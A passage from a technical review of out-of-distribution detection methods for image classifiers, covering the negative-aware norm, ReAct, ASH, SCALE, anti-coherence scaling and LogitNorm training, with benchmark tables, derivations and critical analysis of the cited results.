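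Liu and Qin's figure for the L1 norm is far above the 57.99% that Park and colleagues measured on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The two tests used different OOD sets and perhaps networks that were trained differently.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained on ImageNet. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, no detector was best under every training recipe, and some recipes that improved accuracy through strong regularisation made detection slightly worse on average. These results do not separate the effects of norm and angle, but they make it hard to generalise conclusions about the norm drawn from a single recipe.

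## Corrections for switched-off neurons and evidence against a class

The norm lacks the information carried by the angle between the feature vector and the class weights. Park and colleagues looked for other information that the norm misses. In their hidden classifier, training on familiar images raises activations that count for the correct class and pushes those that count against it towards zero. A familiar image should therefore strongly activate some neurons and leave others inactive. The L1 norm grows with the activity, but inactive neurons add nothing to it.

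A neuron that ReLU has set to zero adds nothing to the hidden logit either. The evidence is in its value before ReLU. In the version of the theorem that Park and colleagues prove for pre-ReLU values, a neuron at −2 with a sign of −1 adds 2 to the hidden logit. ReLU then replaces the −2 with 0, which shows only that the neuron is off.

### The negative-aware norm

Their correction, the negative-aware norm (NAN), recovers some of this information by counting:

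NAN = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

Here ‖h‖₀ is the number of neurons with a positive activation. With ReLU features, the quotient is simply the mean activation of the active neurons. Two feature vectors show the difference:

| Feature vector | L1 norm | Euclidean norm | NAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons at 1.0, the rest off | 20 | 4.47 | 1.0 |
| 60 neurons at 0.4, the rest off | 24 | 3.10 | 0.4 |

The L1 norm ranks the second vector as more familiar. NAN and the Euclidean norm both rank the first higher, NAN by a wide margin. If n neurons all have activation m, the L1 norm is n · m, the Euclidean norm is √n · m and NAN is m, so the three measures differ in how much they grow with the number of active neurons.

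Switching a neuron off raises NAN only if its activation was below the mean of the active neurons. If a vector has 20 neurons at 1.0 and one at 0.1, NAN is 0.957, and it rises to 1.0 when the weak neuron switches off. Even a neuron at 0.001 would lower the score, because the divisor counts it as fully active. NAN is also the same for a vector with 20 neurons at 1.0 as for one with a single neuron at 1.0, if all the other neurons are off.

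The correction makes sense only if familiar images switch off more neurons than unfamiliar ones. Park and colleagues observed this in their own network, where the number of active neurons fell during training and was lower for familiar images. Dietterich and Guyer found more activations above 1 in familiar images, which is compatible because Park and colleagues counted every activation above zero. Familiar images may activate fewer neurons but activate them more strongly, which would give these images a high NAN.

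### Results and combinations

Park and colleagues tested NAN on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Both networks had a projection head, a small network added on top of the main one during training, and h was the head's hidden layer. The ResNet-50 came from earlier work that used a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the feature vectors of a class together and pushes those of different classes apart. They obtained its logits from a linear classifier trained afterwards on the frozen network.

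Two of the competing scores below measure distance to the training data. KNN is the distance from an image's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors. SSD is a Mahalanobis distance to clusters of training vectors and needs no class labels.

| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.88% | 50.06% | 90.7% | 53.2% |
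| Energy | 90.42% | 39.62% | 86.7% | 47.2% |
| ViM | 91.91% | 37.04% | 92.1% | 37.6% |
| KNN | 90.27% | 44.38% | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| SSD | 90.95% | 42.92% | 94.3% | 29.9% |
| NAN | 92.32% | 31.59% | 95.0% | 30.1% |
| NAN with KNN | 92.99% | 29.26% | 95.8% | 25.1% |
| NAN with SSD | 93.42% | 27.51% | 95.7% | 24.3% |

NAN was the best single score on ImageNet, with a clearer lead in FPR95 than in AUROC. On CIFAR-10 it came second to KNN in AUROC. It needs no class labels, stored training features or tuned settings.

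Park and colleagues combine NAN with a distance by dividing the distance by NAN, and they reject images for which the result is large. The combination helps because the two scores fail on different images. SSD reached an AUROC of 96.96% on Textures, compared with 88.09% for NAN, but on SUN, which contains scenes, NAN reached 92.77% and SSD 88.06%. Adding ReAct, a method described below that caps large activations, raised the ImageNet average for NAN with SSD to 94.61%.

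Combining NAN with KNN does not help on every dataset. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with CIDER, a method well suited to KNN, adding NAN raised KNN's average AUROC from 96.77% to 97.57%. But NAN alone accepted 73.82% of the SVHN images as familiar at the usual threshold, and the combination did slightly worse on SVHN than KNN alone.

NAN also works in networks trained without class labels. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise altered copies of the same ImageNet picture, it averaged 87.61%, compared with 84.07% for KNN. In another test, where one CIFAR-10 class was familiar and the other nine were unfamiliar, NAN reached 93.7%, close to the 94.3% of CSI, a specialised method with more complicated training. The training here treated every image as its own class, so these results are consistent with the earlier failure of a network trained with a single label for all images.

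### What the correction contributes

The case for NAN weakens when one looks at where the improvement comes from. Park and colleagues compared it with the plain L1 norm in networks with and without a projection head:

| Network | Layer used as h | L1 norm | NAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Pooled features | 93.27% | 93.56% |
| ResNet-18 with head, CIFAR-10 | Hidden layer of the head | 92.43% | 94.94% |
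| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Pooled features | 87.09% | 86.33% |
| ResNet-50 with head, ImageNet | Hidden layer of the head | 57.99% | 92.32% |

The most striking gain, from 57.99% to 92.32%, was measured on a layer where the L1 norm barely works. On the ordinary pooled features of a ResNet-50, the L1 norm reached 87.09% without the correction and slightly less with it. This difference between layers also helps explain why Liu and Qin measured a much higher result than 57.99% for the L1 norm on ImageNet. The fairest estimate of the benefit is probably the 5.2 points between the best result without a head and the best with one. Even that difference may be partly due to training, because the standard ResNet-50 that Park and colleagues describe was trained with cross-entropy rather than a contrastive loss.

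Pooled features are poorly suited to counting switched-off neurons. Each one is a neuron's average response over positions in the image (49 in a ResNet-50 at the usual input size). It equals zero only if the neuron is off at every position, so even a faint response in one corner makes the neuron count as active. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that pooling mixes the units of the feature map, which makes it hard for training to switch pooled features off.

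Another experiment, on the ImageNet network with a head, compares NAN with each of its two parts, the L1 norm and 1/‖h‖₀, where ‖h‖₀ is the number of active neurons. Fewer active neurons therefore give a higher score. The last column is the residual that ViM subtracts from the energy score.

| OOD set | L1 norm | Count alone | NAN | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 52.06% | 96.58% | 96.94% | 95.09% |
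| SUN | 59.40% | 91.83% | 92.77% | 89.76% |
| Places365 | 61.30% | 90.37% | 91.46% | 85.77% |
| Textures | 59.21% | 87.41% | 88.09% | 96.45% |
| ImageNet-O | 67.97% | 56.76% | 69.74% | 84.24% |
| OpenImage-O | 63.10% | 88.58% | 92.44% | 93.34% |
| Species | 59.42% | 79.55% | 80.09% | 73.72% |
| Average | 60.35% | 84.44% | 87.36% | 88.34% |

On the first four sets, which make up the main benchmark, the count alone averages 91.55%, so the L1 norm adds less than one point. Over all seven sets the norm adds 2.9 points, more than half of which come from ImageNet-O. Park and colleagues conclude that both parts are crucial, but for this network NAN would be more accurately described as a count of active neurons with a small adjustment for their strength. On CIFAR-10 the roles are closer to reversed, because the L1 norm alone reaches 92.40% and the correction adds 2.5 points.

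ImageNet-O remains difficult even for the full NAN score. Its makers selected images from unknown classes that an ImageNet network had classified with high confidence. When NAN accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts 87.95% of the ImageNet-O images. On Textures, NAN trails the residual by more than 8 points. Park and colleagues attribute this weakness to NAN being a form of classifier confidence, which can be high for inputs far from the training data.

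On CIFAR-10, NAN tended to improve as Park and colleagues widened the head's hidden layer from 8 neurons to 4,096, and it varied less with width than the L1 norm did. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which lets through a small part of each negative value, hardly changed the AUROC, while GELU, a smooth alternative, lowered it by about 0.9 points. The result also depends on the choice of layer. In the ImageNet network, the Euclidean norm of the head's 128-dimensional output reached 84.09%, although the L1 norm of the hidden layer just before it was close to chance. NAN has no settings to tune, but it needs a suitable layer, and Park and colleagues had to add a projection head even to test it on a vision transformer.

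### ReAct and ASH: changing the activations before scoring

Other methods modify the feature vector, pass it through the last layer and compute the energy score from the new logits. *ReAct* (2021) caps every activation at a constant c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

The constant c is set from familiar data, for example at the value that 90% of ID activations do not exceed. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* illustrates the motivation with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its neurons have similar average activations on familiar images, but on unfamiliar images the averages vary widely and some are much higher. A few very large activations can then produce a large norm and a large logit. With c = 1, a vector whose only nonzero activation is 10 shrinks to length 1, while a vector with 100 activations of 0.5 keeps its length of 5.

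Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed ASH, which removes small activations instead. For each image, it sets activations below a chosen percentile, often the 90th, to zero. It then treats the rest in one of three ways. ASH-P leaves them unchanged. ASH-B replaces them all with one constant, the original L1 norm divided by the number of remaining neurons. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of all original activations and Q_p is the sum of those that remain.

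| Method | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 86.17% | 58.41% | 81.19% | 68.45% |
| ReAct | 92.95% | 31.43% | 84.47% | 62.27% |
| ASH-P | 89.04% | 50.32% | 82.71% | 64.53% |
| ASH-B | 95.06% | 22.73% | 88.04% | 48.73% |
| ASH-S | 95.12% | 22.80% | 90.02% | 41.40% |

These results are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. The success of ASH-B is surprising, because it discards all differences between the remaining activations. Its logits have a simple form. If n neurons remain and there are no biases, the logit of class k is

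z_k = ‖h‖₁ · (average of w_ki over the n remaining neurons)

ASH-B therefore multiplies the L1 norm by a term that depends only on which neurons were most active. Much of the evidence must come from which neurons those are. In a more extreme test that also supports this, Djurisic and colleagues replaced the remaining activations with random numbers between 0 and 10, and the AUROC on ImageNet was still 90.80%, higher than with the unmodified energy score.

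Both methods can change the predicted class. Using the modified activations for classification lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75% with ReAct and to 74.98% with ASH-S. A system can avoid this loss by classifying with the original activations and rerunning only the last layer on the modified ones for detection.

### SCALE and the effect of an input-dependent factor

ASH-S both prunes and rescales. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, separated the two steps and kept only the rescaling. Their method, SCALE, multiplies the whole feature vector by exp(q), where

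q = Q / Q_p = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above the p-th percentile)

With ReLU features, Q is the L1 norm. Doubling the feature vector doubles both sums, so q depends only on how evenly the activation is spread, not on the vector's length. For example, h = (4, 3, 2, 1) and h = (7, 2, 1, 0) both have an L1 norm of 10. In the first, the two largest activations sum to 7, so q = 10/7 = 1.43 and the factor is 4.17. In the second, they sum to 9, so q = 10/9 = 1.11 and the factor is 3.04.

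Multiplying every image's features by the same constant would achieve little. Without biases, all logits are multiplied by that constant, and the MaxLogit ranking of the images does not change. Scaling by a constant a has the same effect on the ranking by energy or MSP as setting the temperature to 1/a, so those rankings can change somewhat. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a large constant factor widens the average gap in MaxLogit between ID and OOD images without separating them any better, so the size of that gap does not reliably measure a method's success.

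A factor that differs between images can reverse their order. Suppose the feature vector (4, 3, 2, 1) has a MaxLogit of 10 and (7, 2, 1, 0) has one of 12. Multiplying both by 4 gives 40 and 48. Multiplying each by its own factor gives 41.7 and 36.5, so the first image now ranks higher. In general, if M is the original MaxLogit and is positive,

log (scaled MaxLogit) = log M + q

SCALE thus adds a second detector, the spread of the activations, to the logarithm of the first. Without biases, SCALE multiplies all of an image's class scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Xu and colleagues describe the unchanged order as guaranteed, but SCALE doesn't scale the biases, so a class that ranks first because of a large bias could in principle drop in rank. In their ImageNet tests, accuracy remained at 76.18%.

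| Method, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 76.46% | 89.58% | 76.18% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% | 76.18% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 75.58% |
| ASH-S | 79.63% | 96.47% | 75.51% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% | 76.18% |

ASH-S and SCALE used the same percentile, 85, and differ only in pruning. Removing the small activations therefore lost 1.7 points on near-OOD images and almost nothing on far-OOD images. Xu and colleagues also report that pruning without rescaling steadily lowered AUROC. But ASH-P, which prunes without rescaling, beat the energy score by almost three points on ImageNet. The two papers used different OOD sets, so pruning may hurt detection of some kinds of unfamiliar image and help with others.

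To explain why q tends to be larger for familiar images, Xu and colleagues model each image's activations as draws from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero. They prove that if familiar images have a higher mean relative to the standard deviation, then for some range of percentiles their largest activations make up a smaller share of the total, which makes q larger. The evidence for the normal distribution is weak. The researchers tested its fit for each image and took average p-values above 0.05 as support. But if the model were exactly right, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The reported averages range from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet. The model may still be a useful approximation, and the measured values of q clearly separate ImageNet from iNaturalist.

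The same factor can serve as a weight during training. Xu and colleagues trained an existing ResNet-50 for ten more epochs while multiplying each image's features by exp(q) in the gradient of the last layer. With SCALE as the detector, near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.36% to 84.01%. Ten more epochs of ordinary training raised it to 82.67%, so about half of the improvement came from the longer training.

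### A conflict between NAN and SCALE

NAN and SCALE can affect the same activation pattern in opposite ways. In the earlier example, one vector has 20 neurons at 1.0 and the other has 60 at 0.4, in a layer of 100 neurons. Suppose Q_p is the sum of the 15 largest activations, and q is the sum of all activations divided by Q_p. The first vector has q = 20/15 = 1.33, so SCALE multiplies its logits by e^1.33 = 3.8. The second has q = 24/6 = 4 and a factor of e^4 = 54.6. NAN scores the first as more familiar, but SCALE's factor for the second is about 14 times as large.

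This is probably because the two methods use different layers. NAN works best in the hidden layer of a projection head, where familiar images switch off more neurons. SCALE's results come from pooled features, where counting active neurons did not help. A sparse pattern therefore does not seem to be consistent evidence of familiarity.

Zhao and colleagues divided the range of pooled feature activations into 100 intervals and calculated the multipliers, one per interval, that maximised the average difference in MaxLogit between ImageNet and iNaturalist, while holding the overall size of the multipliers fixed. For a ResNet-50, the solution resembled ReAct's cap for large activations. It also reversed the sign of small activations, so that weak activity supporting the top class lowered its logit. In these features, moderate activity appears to be better evidence of familiarity than very weak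 or very strong activity. The calculation used one OOD set, so the best multipliers could differ for others.

### Weighing evidence against the predicted class

None of these methods checks whether the active neurons agree about the class, as the hidden classifier does. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, bring this idea into SCALE, using the real class weights instead of their signs. They split the largest logit, without its bias, into two sums:

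M = C_p − C_n

C_p adds up the products w_i · h_i that raise the logit of the predicted class, and C_n adds up the sizes of those that lower it. The anti-coherence is the share of the total that counts against the class:

A = C_n / (C_p + C_n)

In the earlier four-neuron example, a cat photograph has h = (3, 0, 4, 1) and an unfamiliar image has h = (4, 4, 0, 0). The cat class has the largest logit for both.

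| Image | C_p | C_n | Largest logit | Anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.11 |
| Unfamiliar image | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.20 |

The method multiplies the feature vector by exp(q − λA), where λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 3, the penalty alone multiplies the cat's logits by 0.72 and the unfamiliar image's logits by 0.55. The ratio of their largest logits grows from 1.5 to 1.9.

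MaxLogit already contains a penalty of this kind. Since C_p − C_n equals (C_p + C_n)(1 − 2A), the logarithm of the scaled MaxLogit is

q + log (C_p + C_n) + log (1 − 2A) − λA

For small A, log (1 − 2A) is close to −2A, so conflicting evidence lowers the score even at λ = 0, and λ = 3 makes the penalty about two and a half times as strong. The analysis also applies to the energy score because scaling enlarges the logits until the largest one accounts for nearly all of the score. Kim and colleagues found that in a ResNet-50, MaxLogit made up 92.3% of the energy score for OOD images before scaling and 99.9% afterwards.

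Kim and colleagues also use absolute values of the activations to calculate q, for networks whose features can be negative, such as many transformers. Otherwise, positive and negative activations cancel in the sums that define q. For h = (5, 4, −3, −3), the total is 3 and the two largest activations sum to 9, so q is 0.33. With absolute values, q is 15/9 = 1.67. The change has no effect on networks with ReLU features.

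| Familiar dataset and network | Energy | SCALE | Anti-coherence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 83.71% | 90.24% | 90.65% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 81.33% | 86.66% | 87.27% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B (a transformer) | 64.20% | 63.58% | 83.29% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.64% | 86.21% | 91.62% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 79.48% | 80.64% | 79.38% |

The figures are average AUROCs over near-OOD and far-OOD sets. With Swin-B, using absolute values alone raised SCALE to 77.51%, and the penalty added another 5.8 points. With the ImageNet networks that have ReLU features, the penalty added less than one point. Kim and colleagues suggest that q already captures most of the available information when no activation is negative. But the method beat SCALE by 5.4 points with the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which also has no negative activations.

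The settings chosen for CIFAR-10 suggest another explanation. Of the values of p and λ that Kim and colleagues tried, the best combination used the lowest percentile, 50, and the largest λ, 12. At the 50th percentile, the most active half of the neurons holds at least half of the total activation, so q can vary only between 1 and 2. At the 85th, it can reach almost 7. The best combination therefore gave SCALE's ratio the least influence of any setting tried and used the strongest penalty. SCALE by itself had lowered the energy score's AUROC on this network, so most of the gain probably came from weighing the evidence against the predicted class. FPR95 did not improve. It was 40.68%, compared with 40.38% for plain energy.

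Kim and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no training data, but in practice it needs examples of unfamiliar images, because they chose p and λ with a validation set that contained both ID and OOD images. Even with this tuning, the method did no better than plain energy on CIFAR-100. They suspect that the network learned poor features because it had few training images per class, and note that every method they tested on CIFAR-100 had difficulty detecting even the handwritten digits of MNIST. Poor features alone do not explain the result, since SCALE still improved on energy in the same network.

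## Logit normalisation: training against confidence that grows with the norm

NAN, ReAct and ASH change how a trained network scores an image. Wei and colleagues instead changed the training loss. They argued that cross-entropy makes networks overconfident because it keeps lengthening the logit vector, so their loss, LogitNorm, does not depend on the vector's length. It greatly improved detection on CIFAR images, but their measurements cast doubt on part of the argument.

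The length in question is the logit norm |z|, which differs from the feature norm r. The cat photograph, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, has a logit norm of √21 = 4.58 and a feature norm of 5. If the class weights have length 1, point as far apart as possible and come without biases, the two are related by

|z| = √(K / (K − 1)) · |Ph|

where Ph is the part of the feature vector that lies in the span of the class weights. For ten classes the factor is 1.05. The logit norm therefore tracks the feature norm closely unless much of the feature vector lies outside the span.

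### Why the logits keep growing

Scaling up all the logits of a correctly classified image lowers its loss without changing the prediction:

| Logits of the cat photograph | Probability of cat | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.170 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.980 | 0.021 |
| 16, 8, 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The same holds for a whole training set. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up all its logits always lowers the average cross-entropy. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) had already proved that increasing the feature norm of a correctly classified example lowers its cross-entropy, but used this result to argue that training should make feature vectors longer.

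A network can obtain this reduction in loss just by enlarging the weights of its last layer. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) observed this in small networks trained on arithmetic tasks in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their weight updates increasingly pointed in the direction that scales up the logits. In the output layers, the cosine between the updates and that direction rose to 0.9.

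Weight decay eventually stops the growth. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) tracked the gap between the correct logit and the others in a small transformer that had memorised its training data. With weight decay, the gap levelled off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the Adam optimiser, or about 18.4 at the usual setting. Without weight decay, it kept rising past that point. Wei and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which has no such constant, so the figure does not apply to their networks, though a similar balance between the loss and weight decay probably does.

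Wei and colleagues tracked the average logit norm of a CIFAR-10 network during training. It rose both for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN house numbers, which were not in the training data. Larger weights in the last layer would have this effect, because they lengthen the logit vectors of all images.

Growth in the logit norm alone cannot explain poor detection, because scaling every image's logits by the same factor leaves the MaxLogit ranking unchanged and affects MSP only as a change of temperature would. To harm detection seriously, training would have to lengthen the logit vectors of unfamiliar images by a larger factor than those of familiar ones, or make the lengths vary more within each group.

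### The LogitNorm loss

LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its own length and by a fixed temperature τ before the softmax:

L = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ|z|)) / Σ_k exp(z_k / (τ|z|)) ]

Here y is the correct class. Doubling the logits also doubles |z|, so the loss stays the same. The softmax input always has length 1/τ, so the network can reduce the loss only by turning this vector towards the correct class. Wei and colleagues point out that τ|z| acts as a temperature that differs from image to image. With τ = 0.04, the temperature for the cat photograph is 0.18, and its logits become 21.8, 10.9 and 5.5.

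The gradient shows how training treats the length. If p is the vector of softmax probabilities, e_y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and u the logit vector scaled to length 1, then

dL/dz = (1 / (τ|z|)) · [ (p − e_y) − ((p − e_y) · u) u ]

The second term removes the component of p − e_y that points along the logit vector, so the gradient is perpendicular to z. Perpendicular steps still lengthen a vector slightly, as Draganov and colleagues explained for cosine losses. Weight decay has the opposite effect, and the loss no longer counteracts it, because shortening the logits does not increase the loss.

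*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) had already compared nine losses and regularisers, including a penalty on the logit norm and logit normalisation with a temperature. Wei and colleagues applied logit normalisation to OOD detection. They normalise only during training and compute MSP from the raw logits at test time, so the norm affects the detection score but not the loss.

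### How low the loss can go

Fixing the length of the vector means that the loss cannot reach zero. No component of a vector of length 1/τ can exceed 1/τ or fall below −1/τ. Wei and colleagues therefore imagine the best case as 1/τ for the correct class and −1/τ for all the others, which gives

L ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−2/τ))

For ten classes and τ = 1, this bound is 0.797. But a vector with those components would have length √K/τ, which is too long, so the true minimum is higher.

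To find it, let a be the normalised logit of the correct class. The exponential function is convex, so for a given sum of the wrong logits, their exponentials add up to the least when those logits are all equal. Making them equal cannot lengthen the vector either. Call their common value −c. The loss is then log(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−(a + c))), and the task is to make a + c as large as possible while a² + (K − 1)c² stays within 1/τ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

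a + c ≤ √(1 + 1/(K − 1)) · √(a² + (K − 1)c²) ≤ √(K/(K − 1)) / τ

and therefore

L ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−√(K/(K − 1)) / τ))

The loss reaches this bound when a = (K − 1)c, so no tighter bound is possible. For ten classes the two bounds compare as follows:

| τ | Bound of Wei and colleagues | Exact minimum | Highest possible probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.797 | 1.420 | 24.2% |
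| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.739 | 47.8% |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 99.98% |
| 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Nearly 100% |

Equal probabilities for all ten classes give a loss of 2.30. At τ = 1, even a logit vector in the perfect direction lowers this only to 1.42 and gives the correct class a probability of 24%. With a hundred classes, that probability could not exceed 2.7%. The network could not fit its labels closely however well it recognised the images, and Wei and colleagues warn that such a high minimum loss makes optimisation difficult.

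The floor on the loss is already negligible at τ = 0.1, so it does not fully explain why τ is set as low as 0.04. A smaller temperature also allows the direction of the logit vector to be less precise. If the nine wrong logits are equal, the correct logit must exceed them by 6.8 · τ|z| to bring the loss down to 0.01. That lead is 68% of the logit norm at τ = 0.1 but only 27% at τ = 0.04, and the largest possible lead is 105%. At the lower temperature, training can therefore fit an image that shares features with several classes without forcing its logits into an ideal pattern.

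Face recognition researchers had encountered the same problem with cosine losses. *CosFace* (2018) multiplies normalised scores by a scale s. It reports that training converges poorly or not at all if s is too small, and derives a minimum value for s. The scale corresponds to 1/τ, so τ = 0.04 is equivalent to s = 25.

Wei and colleagues chose τ from values between 0.001 and 0.05 based on how well the network detected Gaussian noise, and used 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The search needs no real OOD images but requires training a separate network for each value.

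### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In the main experiments, Wei and colleagues trained a WRN-40-2 for 200 epochs with either cross-entropy or LogitNorm, keeping all other settings the same. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested on Textures, SVHN, Places365, iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN. They scored inputs with MSP, energy, GradNorm and ODIN. ODIN is a variant of MSP that divides the logits by a large temperature, here 1,000, and slightly alters the image before scoring it. The table gives the average FPR95.

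| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.49% |
| ODIN | 40.32% | 12.95% | 70.71% | 58.13% |
| Energy | 26.82% | 19.14% | 70.87% | 65.46% |
| GradNorm | 58.98% | 17.78% | 87.01% | 61.89% |

With MSP on CIFAR-10, LogitNorm cut the share of accepted OOD images by 34 points and raised AUROC from 91.55% to 96.91%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because anyone using the ordinary network could lower the share of accepted OOD images to 26.82% by switching from MSP to the energy score, without retraining. Compared with the best score for the ordinary network, the best LogitNorm result still lowers that share by about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, which are large gains for changing one line of the loss.

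The energy score benefited least and also needed a lower temperature. At T = 1, it barely responds to differences in length between the short logit vectors that LogitNorm produces, so Wei and colleagues lowered T to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, which brings the energy score close to MaxLogit.

Short logits affect MSP in the opposite way, since they act like a higher temperature and keep MSP from levelling off near 1. This effect alone could explain part of the improvement in MSP, but the ODIN results for the ordinary network suggest that it is a small part at most. Even with a very high temperature and altered images, FPR95 fell only to 40.32%, and AUROC dropped to 87.21%.

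The gains on CIFAR-100 were uneven across test sets. FPR95 with MSP fell by 54 points on cropped LSUN and by 33 on SVHN, which together account for about two thirds of the total improvement. On Places365, FPR95 fell only from 81.09% to 80.20% with MSP and rose slightly with the energy score. All six test sets contain digits, textures or scenes, so the experiments do not test detection of unfamiliar objects that closely resemble the training classes.

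The CIFAR-10 results hardly depended on the architecture. FPR95 with MSP fell from 47.74% to 15.82% with a ResNet-34 and from 50.41% to 18.57% with a DenseNet. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points in all three networks, although Ding, Liu and colleagues later measured somewhat larger drops in accuracy in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025).

### A norm penalty shrinks the logits but worsens detection

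If long logit vectors were the problem, any method that shortened them should help. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy:

L = cross-entropy + λ|z|

With λ = 0.05, the penalty made the logits almost as short as LogitNorm did. The table gives average logit norms for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, along with MSP's performance.

| Training loss | ID norm | OOD norm | Ratio | AUROC on SVHN | FPR95 on SVHN | FPR95, average of six sets |
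|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 93.48% | 50.33% | 49.52% |
| Norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 71.87% | 62.02% | 57.62% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 98.47% | 8.03% | 15.65% |

The penalty reduced the average norm of familiar images by 85%, yet detection became worse, so the size of the logits cannot be the main cause of the problem. The penalised network gives OOD images a norm of 1.74, which Wei and colleagues call large, but it is large only relative to the 1.90 of familiar images.

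The ratio between the two groups' logit norms fits the results better than the absolute difference, and it is a more sensible comparison because it does not depend on the overall scale of the logits. With LogitNorm, the logit vectors of familiar images are three times as long as those of SVHN images, but they are only 17% longer with cross-entropy and 9% longer with the penalty. The absolute difference is largest with cross-entropy, at 1.89, and only 0.99 with LogitNorm.

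The ratio does not fully explain why AUROC on SVHN is almost 22 points lower with the penalty than with cross-entropy, since the ratio itself is only slightly lower. Averages do not show how much the norms vary within each group, and MSP also depends on the direction of the logit vector. The penalty must have made the directions less informative or the norms more varied.

Poor optimisation may have contributed. The penalised network sometimes failed to converge when λ was large. A simple calculation suggests that something besides the penalty kept the logits short. With ten classes, the penalised loss for a logit vector pointing perfectly at the correct class is lowest at a norm of 4.9, where the benefit of further lengthening falls to 0.05 per unit. The measured average norm was 1.90. Weight decay and imperfect directions would both lower the norm, but the gap is wide enough that the penalised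 network may have been a bad classifier. The published comparison lists the network's norms and detection results but not its accuracy.

LogitNorm makes the loss independent of the logit norm instead of penalising large norms. A penalty pushes the network to shorten the logits of every training image, and cross-entropy pushes it to lengthen those of every image it classifies correctly, so both change the norm for purposes unrelated to detection. When the loss ignores the norm, the norm can vary with how strongly an image activates the features that separate the classes. It would then be small for unfamiliar images if, as Dietterich and Guyer propose, they lack those features. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Wei and colleagues leave a theoretical account of why LogitNorm helps to future work.

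GradNorm's results give some evidence that the feature norm became more informative as well, since GradNorm's score has the L1 feature norm as a factor. For the CIFAR-100 network, LogitNorm raised GradNorm's average AUROC from 52.84% to 81.41%. On iSUN, GradNorm's AUROC rose from well below chance to 77.39%. The feature norm cannot account for all of this gain, because the score's other factor, the unevenness of the class probabilities, also improved once the probabilities were no longer concentrated near 1. But in Zhang and Xiang's experiments, cosine classifiers, whose loss also ignores the feature norm, made that norm a better detector too.

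### Why the raw probabilities are far too low

LogitNorm badly distorts the network's stated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Dataset and treatment | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, raw logits | 3.20% | 66.95% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.66% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100, raw logits | 11.69% | 70.45% |
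| CIFAR-100, temperature scaling | 2.18% | 1.67% |

The large errors come from a mismatch between training and testing. During training the softmax receives vectors of length 1/0.04 = 25, but at test time it receives the raw logits, whose average length is 1.48. With ten classes, a vector of that length can give a class a probability of at most 35%. The network classifies 94.69% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so an ECE of 66.95% implies an average confidence of about 28%, assuming it is underconfident throughout.

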